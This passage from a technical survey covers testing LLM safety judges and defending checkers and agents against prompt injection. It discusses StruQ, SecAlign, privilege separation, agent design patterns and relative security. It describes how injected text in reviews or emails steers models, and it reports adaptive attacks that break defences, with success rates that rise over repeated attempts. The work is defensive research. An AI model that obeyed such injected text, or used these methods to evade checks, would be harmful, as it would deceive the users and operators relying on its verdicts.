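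| Judge | Changed between identical runs | Excess, all equivalent rewrites | Excess, moved exceptions only | Changed from strict to lenient policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 6.8% | 1.1% | 2.7% | 61.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.7% | 3.6% | 6.4% | 32.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 5.0% | 3.5% | 9.1% | 70.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1.1% | 7.6% | 6.6% | 35.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6.3% | −0.8% | −0.8% | 59.0% |

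The excess was statistically significant for Claude, DeepSeek and Gemini. All but one of the 516 changes from the strict to the lenient policy went in the expected direction, so the policy clearly affects the judges' decisions.

The lenient policy changed at least 32% of verdicts, while no equivalent rewrite changed more than about 10% beyond the normal variation. These figures don't support Weng and colleagues' conclusion that judges respond to meaningful and meaningless changes "with comparable strength". The smaller effect still matters in practice, because if a company tidies up its policy without intending to change its meaning, a few percent of its checker's verdicts may change.

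GPT-5.6 Sol, a larger model added as a check, had no excess flips but scored only 0.54 out of 1 on the study's summary measure and was labeled "fragile". It lost points only under the third principle, because 31% of its changed verdicts involved a clear case and an equivalent rewrite, which the study counts as unreasonable.

The 31% figure is hard to interpret because the study doesn't subtract normal variation from it. The sample had 100 clear cases and 50 ambiguous ones, and three of the five types of rewrite were equivalent. If changes occurred at random across cases and rewrites, 40% of them (2/3 × 3/5) would count as unreasonable, so a judge that is only slightly random could produce a figure of 31%.

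The results also depend on the policy. Of the four original judges, GPT-5.4-mini had the smallest excess under the main policy and the largest under a second one. A developer would need to repeat the test with the policy the checker will use.

**Unreadable verdicts** complicate the result for Gemini 3 Flash. Weng and colleagues asked for JSON in the prompt but didn't enforce a schema, because some providers support enforcement better than others. They excluded 55 of Gemini's 300 items because at least one repeated run was unreadable. Each of the other 245 items had three equivalent policy rewrites, which gave 735 pairs of verdicts. In 153 of those pairs, the verdict under the rewritten policy was malformed.

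The 7.6% in the table covers only the 582 readable pairs. If the verdict had changed in all 153 unreadable pairs, the excess over all 735 pairs would be 26.6%. The study treats these two figures as bounds, but the excess could be as low as about 6% if the verdict had changed in none of the 153. The uncertainty from the unreadable verdicts is far larger than the difference between any two judges in the table, and reporting 7.6% without mentioning them would hide it.

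### What can serve as an oracle for a verdict?

Software testing works almost unchanged on the code around a model. With a verdict format as small as Triton AI's, a tester knows in advance how a parser should treat any string. A single misread string proves there is a bug, however rarely it occurs, and a developer can usually find and fix the line responsible.

The model's judgement has no such exact oracle, so testers have to rely on imperfect substitutes. Even a clear failure doesn't show what to fix. *From Untestable to Testable* (2026) points out that the cause may lie somewhere in billions of parameters.

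Human labels are the most direct substitute, but the ORFuzz survey shows how often people disagree. *Specification-Based Testing of Large Language Models* (2026) narrows the disagreement by basing its tests on the safety claims in a model's documentation. Those claims determine whether the model should refuse a given prompt, and it is easier to settle whether a model behaves as documented than whether a prompt is harmful. A checker's written policy could serve the same purpose, although someone would still have to interpret it in borderline cases.

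**Agreement between checkers** is a less reliable test than agreement between parsers. In Weng and colleagues' study, pairs of judges agreed on only 63–88% of identical items before anyone reworded the policy, so a fuzzer that reported every disagreement would flag at least 12% of ordinary items. However, rewording the policy changed different judges' verdicts on mostly different items, so a second judge might expose many of the errors that rewording causes.

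**Invariance** tests check whether a model's answers to related inputs are consistent, so the tester doesn't need to know the right answer. Researchers call this metamorphic testing. *From Untestable to Testable* ran about 560,000 such tests on three older LLMs, using 36 rules such as "a paraphrase should not change the answer". On average 18% of the tests failed, and for one rule 80% did.

The team warns that some of these failures may not be real. A rewrite can accidentally change the meaning, and two differently worded answers can both be acceptable. Structured checkers largely avoid the second problem because a program can compare two fixed labels exactly, but they still have the first. In *Same Question, Different Answers* (2026), people checked about 1,250 pairs of questions that had passed an automatic test for equivalence, and agreement was 92–98%. The remaining 2–8% is about as large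 as most of the effects Weng and colleagues were trying to measure.

Weng and colleagues checked their rewrites more carefully than most. Three people compared each policy with its rewrite on six points, including the rule's strength, scope and exceptions, and a rewrite passed only if all three found all six unchanged. Of the rewrites meant to be equivalent, 97% passed the first time, and the LLM redid the rest until they passed.

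A lawyer might dispute some of the study's examples. One original rule forbids sharing private information without verified authorization. The version that moves the exception to the front says that sharing with authorization is acceptable. The original doesn't strictly imply this, since another rule could still forbid it. The synonym version replaces "authorization" with "consent", but a court can authorize a disclosure that the person concerned never consented to. Weng and colleagues accept that moving an exception may make it more prominent, and they repeated part of the analysis without those rewrites. Unreasonable changes still made up 15–34% of the rest.

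A template can reduce this problem, because a tester can read every phrase it might add. *Not Self-Decidable* (2026) asked models which rules an automated checker could verify, then restated the rules using LLM paraphrases and fixed templates that used no model. With the templates, Claude Opus changed its own label on 33% of disputed rules but only 5% of undisputed ones, while GPT-4o changed its own on 44% and 7%. The results depended on the rewriting method as well as the model, so a single set of paraphrases can mislead a tester about how stable a checker is.

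Developers can also use invariance in training. *Guarding the Meaning* (2025) found that guard models often changed their labels when a text was paraphrased, and that training them to give consistent predictions across paraphrases reduced this considerably. But consistency doesn't guarantee accuracy. In one of Weng and colleagues' cases, an agent correctly refused a clearly illegal request. The judge called the refusal unsafe every time under the original policy, then called it safe when the exception was moved to the front. The study counts this change as a failure of the judge, although the second verdict was right. A judge that called the refusal unsafe under both versions would have passed the invariance test despite being wrong.

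## What is gained and lost by restricting the inputs that reach a checker?

A program that takes a time of day as input can follow LangSec's advice to accept the least powerful input language, but a checker that reads kettle reviews can't, because customers write in ordinary language. Researchers have still found ways to limit what reaches a language model, or what can happen after the model reads it. Most of this work protects agents, which call tools, and the protection doesn't always carry over to a model that only returns a verdict.

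### How much can a field carry?

A field with *N* possible values carries at most log₂ *N* bits of information.

| Field | Possible values | Maximum capacity |
|---|---|---|
| Yes or no | 2 | 1 bit |
| One of four categories | 4 | 2 bits |
| Two scores from 0 to 10 | 121 | 6.9 bits |
| 500 printable ASCII characters | 95⁵⁰⁰ | about 3,285 bits |

ASCII has 95 printable characters, counting the space, so each one carries up to log₂ 95, or 6.57 bits. An arbitrary 40-character instruction needs up to 263 bits, which fits easily in the text field but not in any of the others.

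A field that allows only a few values can still hold the wrong one. An attacker who controls a yes/no field can't use it to make requests, but can change "no" to "yes", which is enough to approve a fake review.

Capacity depends on range and length as well as type. A whole number with 989 digits can encode any text of 500 characters, so a designer who allows numbers has to set a maximum value for each number and a maximum length for any list of them.

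### Passing on numbers and choices instead of text

Jacob, Alghamdi and colleagues (2025), in *Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation*, built agents around such fields. Their method has three steps:

1. A quarantined model reads the untrusted text. It can't choose the actions that the agent finally takes.
2. It fills in a form, called a handoff, that the developer designed for the task. Every field is a whole number, a decimal number, a true/false value or a choice from a fixed list. Constrained output enforces the form.
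3. A privileged model, which does choose the actions, reads the form and never sees the text.

The quarantined model can also store text in a sealed variable that the privileged model can't read. Ordinary software can then copy the text to where the user needs it.

The method assumes an attacker who writes some of the text the agent reads and wants the agent to do a different task. Attacks that only feed the agent false information are out of scope.

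One of the three test agents shops online and reads product reviews. The quarantined model gives each review two scores from 0 to 10, for how strongly it supports the product and how relevant it is. The privileged model receives only the median scores and the number of reviews. Another agent arranges meetings by email and receives a list of proposed time slots. A third fixes software bugs and receives the type of bug, the likely size of the fix, and the numbers of the suspect files and lines.

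| Agent | Tasks completed, undefended | Tasks completed, defended | Attacks that worked, undefended | Attacks that worked, defended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shopping | 21.8% | 22.4% | 31.7% | 0% |
| Scheduling | 90.0% | 91.0% | 63.0% | 0% |
| Bug fixing | 68.3% | 45.0% | 98.9% | 0% |

The zeros follow from the design, so they don't depend on how good the test attacks were. The loss in performance is clearest for bug fixing, where the defended agent solved about 42 fewer of the 180 problems. A bug report explains in words what went wrong, and a list of line numbers leaves most of that out.

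The shopping result is weaker evidence that little is lost. The benchmark had no reviews, so the researchers generated some with GPT-4o. The benchmark scores a purchase by how well the product matches the customer's request, and the agent could still read the product description, so it could do equally well without learning anything from the reviews.

The scheduling agent may also let untrusted text reach the privileged model. It copies a sealed description of each meeting, derived from the other person's emails, into the user's calendar, which the privileged model reads. If the model reads the full entry when arranging a later meeting, it will see the untrusted text. Jacob and colleagues tested each email thread separately, so their results wouldn't show this.

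A reviewer can still trick the quarantined model into giving a score of ten. The shopping agent limits the damage by taking the median of many scores, which one manipulated score can hardly change. A checker evaluates each review separately, so it can't limit the damage this way.

### A strict grammar for messages between agents

A fixed form suits a single application, but agents from different organizations need a common language that they can extend as their work changes. *CBCL* (O'Connor, 2026) presents a language that can be extended without leaving the deterministic context-free class.

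Every message is a nested list in parentheses, such as `(tell @bob "The meeting is at 3pm")`. The language has eight basic message types, and agents can define more in extensions called dialects. A dialect definition is itself a message, so the same parser reads both. The receiving program handles a message in stages:

1. It parses the whole message and rejects anything that doesn't fit the grammar.
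2. If the message defines a dialect, it checks the definition against three rules before installing it.
3. If the message uses an installed dialect, it replaces the new message type with basic ones by filling in a template. It does this once and doesn't expand the result again.

The rules forbid a template from referring to itself, directly or through other templates. They limit nesting to 64 levels, expanded text to 8,192 characters and checking time to one second. They also forbid any dialect from redefining a basic message type.

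Adding dialects might have made the language harder to parse, because a combination of two deterministic languages isn't always deterministic. CBCL avoids this by requiring each message in a dialect to begin with the dialect's unique name, so the parser can select the right grammar as soon as it reads the name.

O'Connor proved these properties in Lean, software that checks each step of a proof. The 176 theorems show, among other things, that the parser accepts exactly the specified messages and that adding a valid dialect keeps the language in its class. Lean also produced a working parser from the proofs. A faster version written in Rust has not been proved correct, but O'Connor tests it against the proved one.

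CBCL is designed for settings where any other agent may be hostile and send malicious dialects, with no central authority to stop it. In tests, the program rejected or halted self-expanding templates, excessive nesting, oversized expansions and attempts to redefine a basic message. It processed a simple message in under 400 nanoseconds, so speed is not a reason to avoid it.

The restrictions limit what dialects can express. A template can't add up the items on an invoice, compute a checksum or check that a reply belongs to an earlier conversation. Applications have to do this in their own code. O'Connor checked five sample dialects, for uses such as farming and email, but didn't measure how well agents complete tasks with them.

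O'Connor argues that CBCL addresses the parser-level weakness behind prompt injection, because an agent's parser never confuses instructions with data. This is true of the parser, but a quoted string can contain any text, and a language model that reads it may follow instructions in it. O'Connor accepts that the guarantee covers only the parser and the template expander. Similarly, the chat template that carries a kettle review fixes the format around the review but doesn't restrict what the review says.

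### Teaching the model which text to obey

Chen, Piet and colleagues (2024), in *StruQ*, left the untrusted text free and tried to change how the model treats it. StruQ takes the developer's instruction and the untrusted data as two separate inputs and processes them as follows:

1. A program joins the two with reserved tokens that mark where each part begins.
2. It deletes any copy of those markers from the data, and repeats the deletion until none is left, because removing one copy can join the halves of another.
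3. A specially trained model reads the result and answers only the instruction.

The model learns the last step from its training data. Half of the examples are ordinary. In the other half, every example with a data part has a second instruction added there, sometimes after a fake answer and imitation markers. The target response still addresses only the real instruction. Examples without a data part stay unchanged.

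The attacker knows the instruction and the format and can write anything in the data, but can't alter the instruction. Chen and colleagues tested two models with about 7 billion parameters each, both now old.

| | Llama, undefended | Llama with StruQ | Mistral, undefended | Mistral with StruQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most successful handwritten attack | 96% | 1% | 96% | 2% |
| Attacks written by another model (TAP) | 97% | 9% | 100% | 36% |
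| Attacks optimized using the model's internals (GCG) | 97% | 58% | 99% | 56% |
| Answers preferred to a reference model's | 67.2% | 67.6% | 80.0% | 78.7% |

StruQ barely reduced usefulness because it removed almost nothing from the text. It also gave no guarantee of security. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) collected results from other teams that later designed attacks specifically for each defence. On two benchmarks, these attacks succeeded against StruQ 80–100% of the time.

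Its successors have had mixed results. SecAlign trained the model to prefer the right answer over the attacker's, but *Meta-SecAlign* (2025) found that this significantly reduced usefulness, especially for agents. Meta-SecAlign kept nearly all its usefulness, and in May *LocalAlign* (2026) described it as the state of the art among defences that retrain the model. In October, *SecPO* (2026) reported that three adaptive attacks broke Meta-SecAlign 85–95% of the time. SecPO's training reduced their success rate to 7–12% without lowering average usefulness.

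A success rate of 7% is still too high if an attacker can try again. Narisetty and colleagues cite tests of Claude Opus 4.5, an older model, in which attacks on a coding agent succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63.0% with a hundred. A reviewer who can keep resubmitting a review has the same advantage.

Of these proposals, StruQ is the closest to a checker. Chen and colleagues illustrate it with a model that answers yes or no to whether an email is trying to sell something. But their experiments mostly counted an attack as successful if the model printed a particular word. A checker limited to two answers could never print that word, but an attacker would only need it to give the wrong answer. The published rates therefore don't show how often StruQ would prevent a false verdict.

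StruQ's filter would also alter some of the evidence. It deletes every pair of hash signs from the data because attackers can use them to imitate StruQ's markers. If a review used hash signs for headings, the model would receive a slightly different version from the one customers see, and this kind of mismatch causes parser differentials. Encoding the review separately protects the real markers without deleting anything.

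### Restricting what can happen after the model reads

A designer can also assume that the model will sometimes obey hostile text, and try to limit the consequences. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) describes six ways to build agents on the principle that untrusted input, once read, must not be able to trigger any action that could do harm.

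| Pattern | How it works | What an attacker can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a list of fixed actions and never sees their results | Make a request that leads to the wrong permitted action |
| Plan, then execute | The model fixes its list of tool calls before it reads any untrusted data | Change what goes into a call, such as the body of an email |
| Map-reduce | A separate model reads each document and returns a restricted answer, and the program then combines the answers | Distort the answer about the attacker's own document |
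| Dual LLM | A model with tools handles untrusted text only through sealed variables, which a model without tools fills in | Corrupt the contents of a variable |
| Code, then execute | The model writes a program in advance, and the program then processes the untrusted data | Corrupt the data that passes through the program |
| Context minimization | Software removes the user's request before the model writes its reply | Influence whatever an earlier step took from the request |

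The patterns defend against attacks hidden in documents, and some also defend against attacks by users. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues work through ten applications and discuss the tradeoffs of each design, but report no measurements.

If a model summarizes product reviews by reading them all together, a single hostile review can change its summary of every product. With map-reduce, a separate model reads each review and returns an assessment in fixed categories, such as "good price" or "easy to use". A hostile review can then distort only its own assessment, which its author could have done by writing a glowing review. But the customer has to think of the relevant categories and may miss some if the product is unfamiliar. Asking a model to suggest categories first can help.

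In another example, the checker is a classifier that turns away off-topic questions to a furniture shop's chatbot. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues consider this a weak defence. The classifier makes one decision about the whole message, so an attacker can combine a permitted question with a forbidden one. If the classifier is a language model, the attacker can also try to inject instructions into it.

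CaMeL, which applies such restrictions through the code-then-execute pattern, completed 77% of the tasks in the AgentDojo benchmark, compared with 84% for an undefended agent. None of the attacks it was designed to stop succeeded.

Narisetty and colleagues, who work for a security company, tested Progent, which checks each tool call against a set of rules. On a small open model, Progent cut the average success rate of attacks from 25.8% to 4.2%. An attack designed to get around Progent succeeded only 2.6% of the time. But the share of tasks completed fell from 45.2% to 27.1%, and each task needed about 15 times as many model calls.

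The failure of the adaptive attack is only weak evidence that Progent is secure. The researchers wrote a single attack by hand, and they suspect that making it look harmless to Progent also made the agent less likely to obey it. They did not try a stronger attack that uses only permitted actions.

### What can be proved, and relative to what?

Only a proof can cover attacks that nobody has tried, because tests show only that certain attacks failed. Before proving anything, a researcher has to define what counts as a failure. One possible rule is that nothing an attacker sees may depend on the user's private data. This rule is too strict for an assistant that sends its owner's calendar to anyone who asks for a meeting, because the assistant reveals private data on purpose.

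*On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (Dongol, 2026) defines an agent's security by comparing it with a hypothetical reference agent. Both agents follow the same plan and use the same software to allow or refuse tool calls, but the reference agent's model never obeys untrusted text. The real agent is *relatively secure* if all of its leaks also occur in the reference agent.

Suppose an attacker sends the real agent the same input in two situations that differ only in the private data, and sees different results. The agent passes only if the attacker could also tell those two situations apart by sending some input, possibly a different one, to the reference agent and observing the results.

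By this standard, tricking the assistant into sending the calendar is not a leak, because the attacker could have obtained it with an ordinary meeting request. It would be a leak if the attacker also got the assistant to include a password-reset code, which the reference agent would never send in response to a meeting request.

Dongol's main result, the fence theorem, is that an agent is relatively secure, whatever its plan, if at the moment it first reads untrusted text the software permanently withdraws every tool that an injection could use. Withdrawing the tools later isn't enough. If an agent reads a hostile email and loses its ability to send messages only afterward, the injection can act in between.

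The theorem applies only when each injection triggers a single tool call and the private data doesn't affect when the model obeys. Every call must also go through the controlling software, and the attacker must not see refused calls or the timing of the agent's steps. Dongol checked the proofs with the proof assistant Isabelle/HOL and used the same framework to judge 25 small example agents, several of which leak.

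If nothing that enters the model's context can act as an instruction, the real agent behaves exactly like the reference agent and is relatively secure under any plan. Typed fields can meet this condition if the model doesn't treat a permitted value as a command, which is a modest assumption when the value is a score from 0 to 10. For StruQ, which trains the model to ignore instructions in data, the condition remains an unproved assumption.

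Relative security doesn't measure usefulness. Software that refuses every tool call passes, because the reference agent can't do anything either. The basic definition also doesn't limit how much an injection reveals. Suppose an agent is meant to answer yes or no when anyone guesses a four-digit code. The software still passes if an injection can make the agent send the whole code (13.3 bits), because for any two codes there is a guess that would tell them apart. Dongol gives a stricter definition that rules this out by requiring the guess to be chosen without knowing the codes.

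Even a one-bit field can leak private data. In one of the 25 examples, a quarantined model reads hostile text together with the user's private notes, and its answer decides whether the agent sends out a 1 or a 0. The attacker can make that answer depend on the notes to learn one bit about them. Jacob and colleagues' scheduling agent avoids this problem because its quarantined model reads the emails but not the calendar.

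### Why can't a checker do without the text?

Suppose a shop used the shopping agent's form to restrict its checker's input. One model would read each kettle review and pass on two whole-number scores from 0 to 10, and the checker would use only those scores to decide whether the review was fake. There are only 121 possible pairs of scores, and the checker couldn't distinguish between reviews with the same pair.

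If 100 reviews have the same scores and five are fake, the checker can publish all five fakes or block all 95 honest reviews. It could also block some at random, but it can't pick out the fakes, because the form removed any wording that distinguished them.

More fields would create more groups, but the shop would have to know in advance which features matter. It could add a field for whether the review is fake. The checker behind the form would then be safe from injection, but only because the first model would make the judgement instead, after reading the full text and any instruction hidden in it.

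Agents can often avoid this problem because their important decisions don't depend on the wording of untrusted text. A scheduling agent, for example, needs a time, which fits in a small field. Narisetty and colleagues think the deepest open problem for defences that control an agent's actions is how to handle tasks where an important action has to depend on untrusted text. Content checking is nearly always such a task, because the verdict is supposed to depend on the text.

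| Proposal | Designed for | What it could do for a checker of reviews |
|---|---|---|
| CBCL | Messages between agents | Make the frame around the review unambiguous, while the review stays free text |
| Type-directed privilege separation | Agents | Keep the review away from any model that acts on the verdict, but not from the model that judges it |
| StruQ | Any application that separates instructions from data, including classifiers | Make the checker less likely to obey the review, without a guarantee |
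| Design patterns | Mostly agents | Stop one review from affecting verdicts on others |
| Relative security | Agents with private data and tools | Very little, since a false "safe" usually reveals no secret |

A shop can still restrict nearly everything except the review itself. It can take the policy only from its own staff, give the checker one review at a time and no tools, and accept only two verdicts. It should also be careful about passing the checker's written reasoning to a second model that takes over difficult cases, because a hostile review could use that reasoning to send thousands of bits to the second model. Passing on only the verdict closes that channel, though the second model still has to read the review.

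Checkers that judge an agent's actions can go further. A proposed payment has a recipient, an amount and perhaps a message. Ordinary code can compare the recipient with an approved list and the amount with a limit, and no wording in the message can change either result. Only the message needs a language model, and the program can require all three checks to pass before it sends the money.
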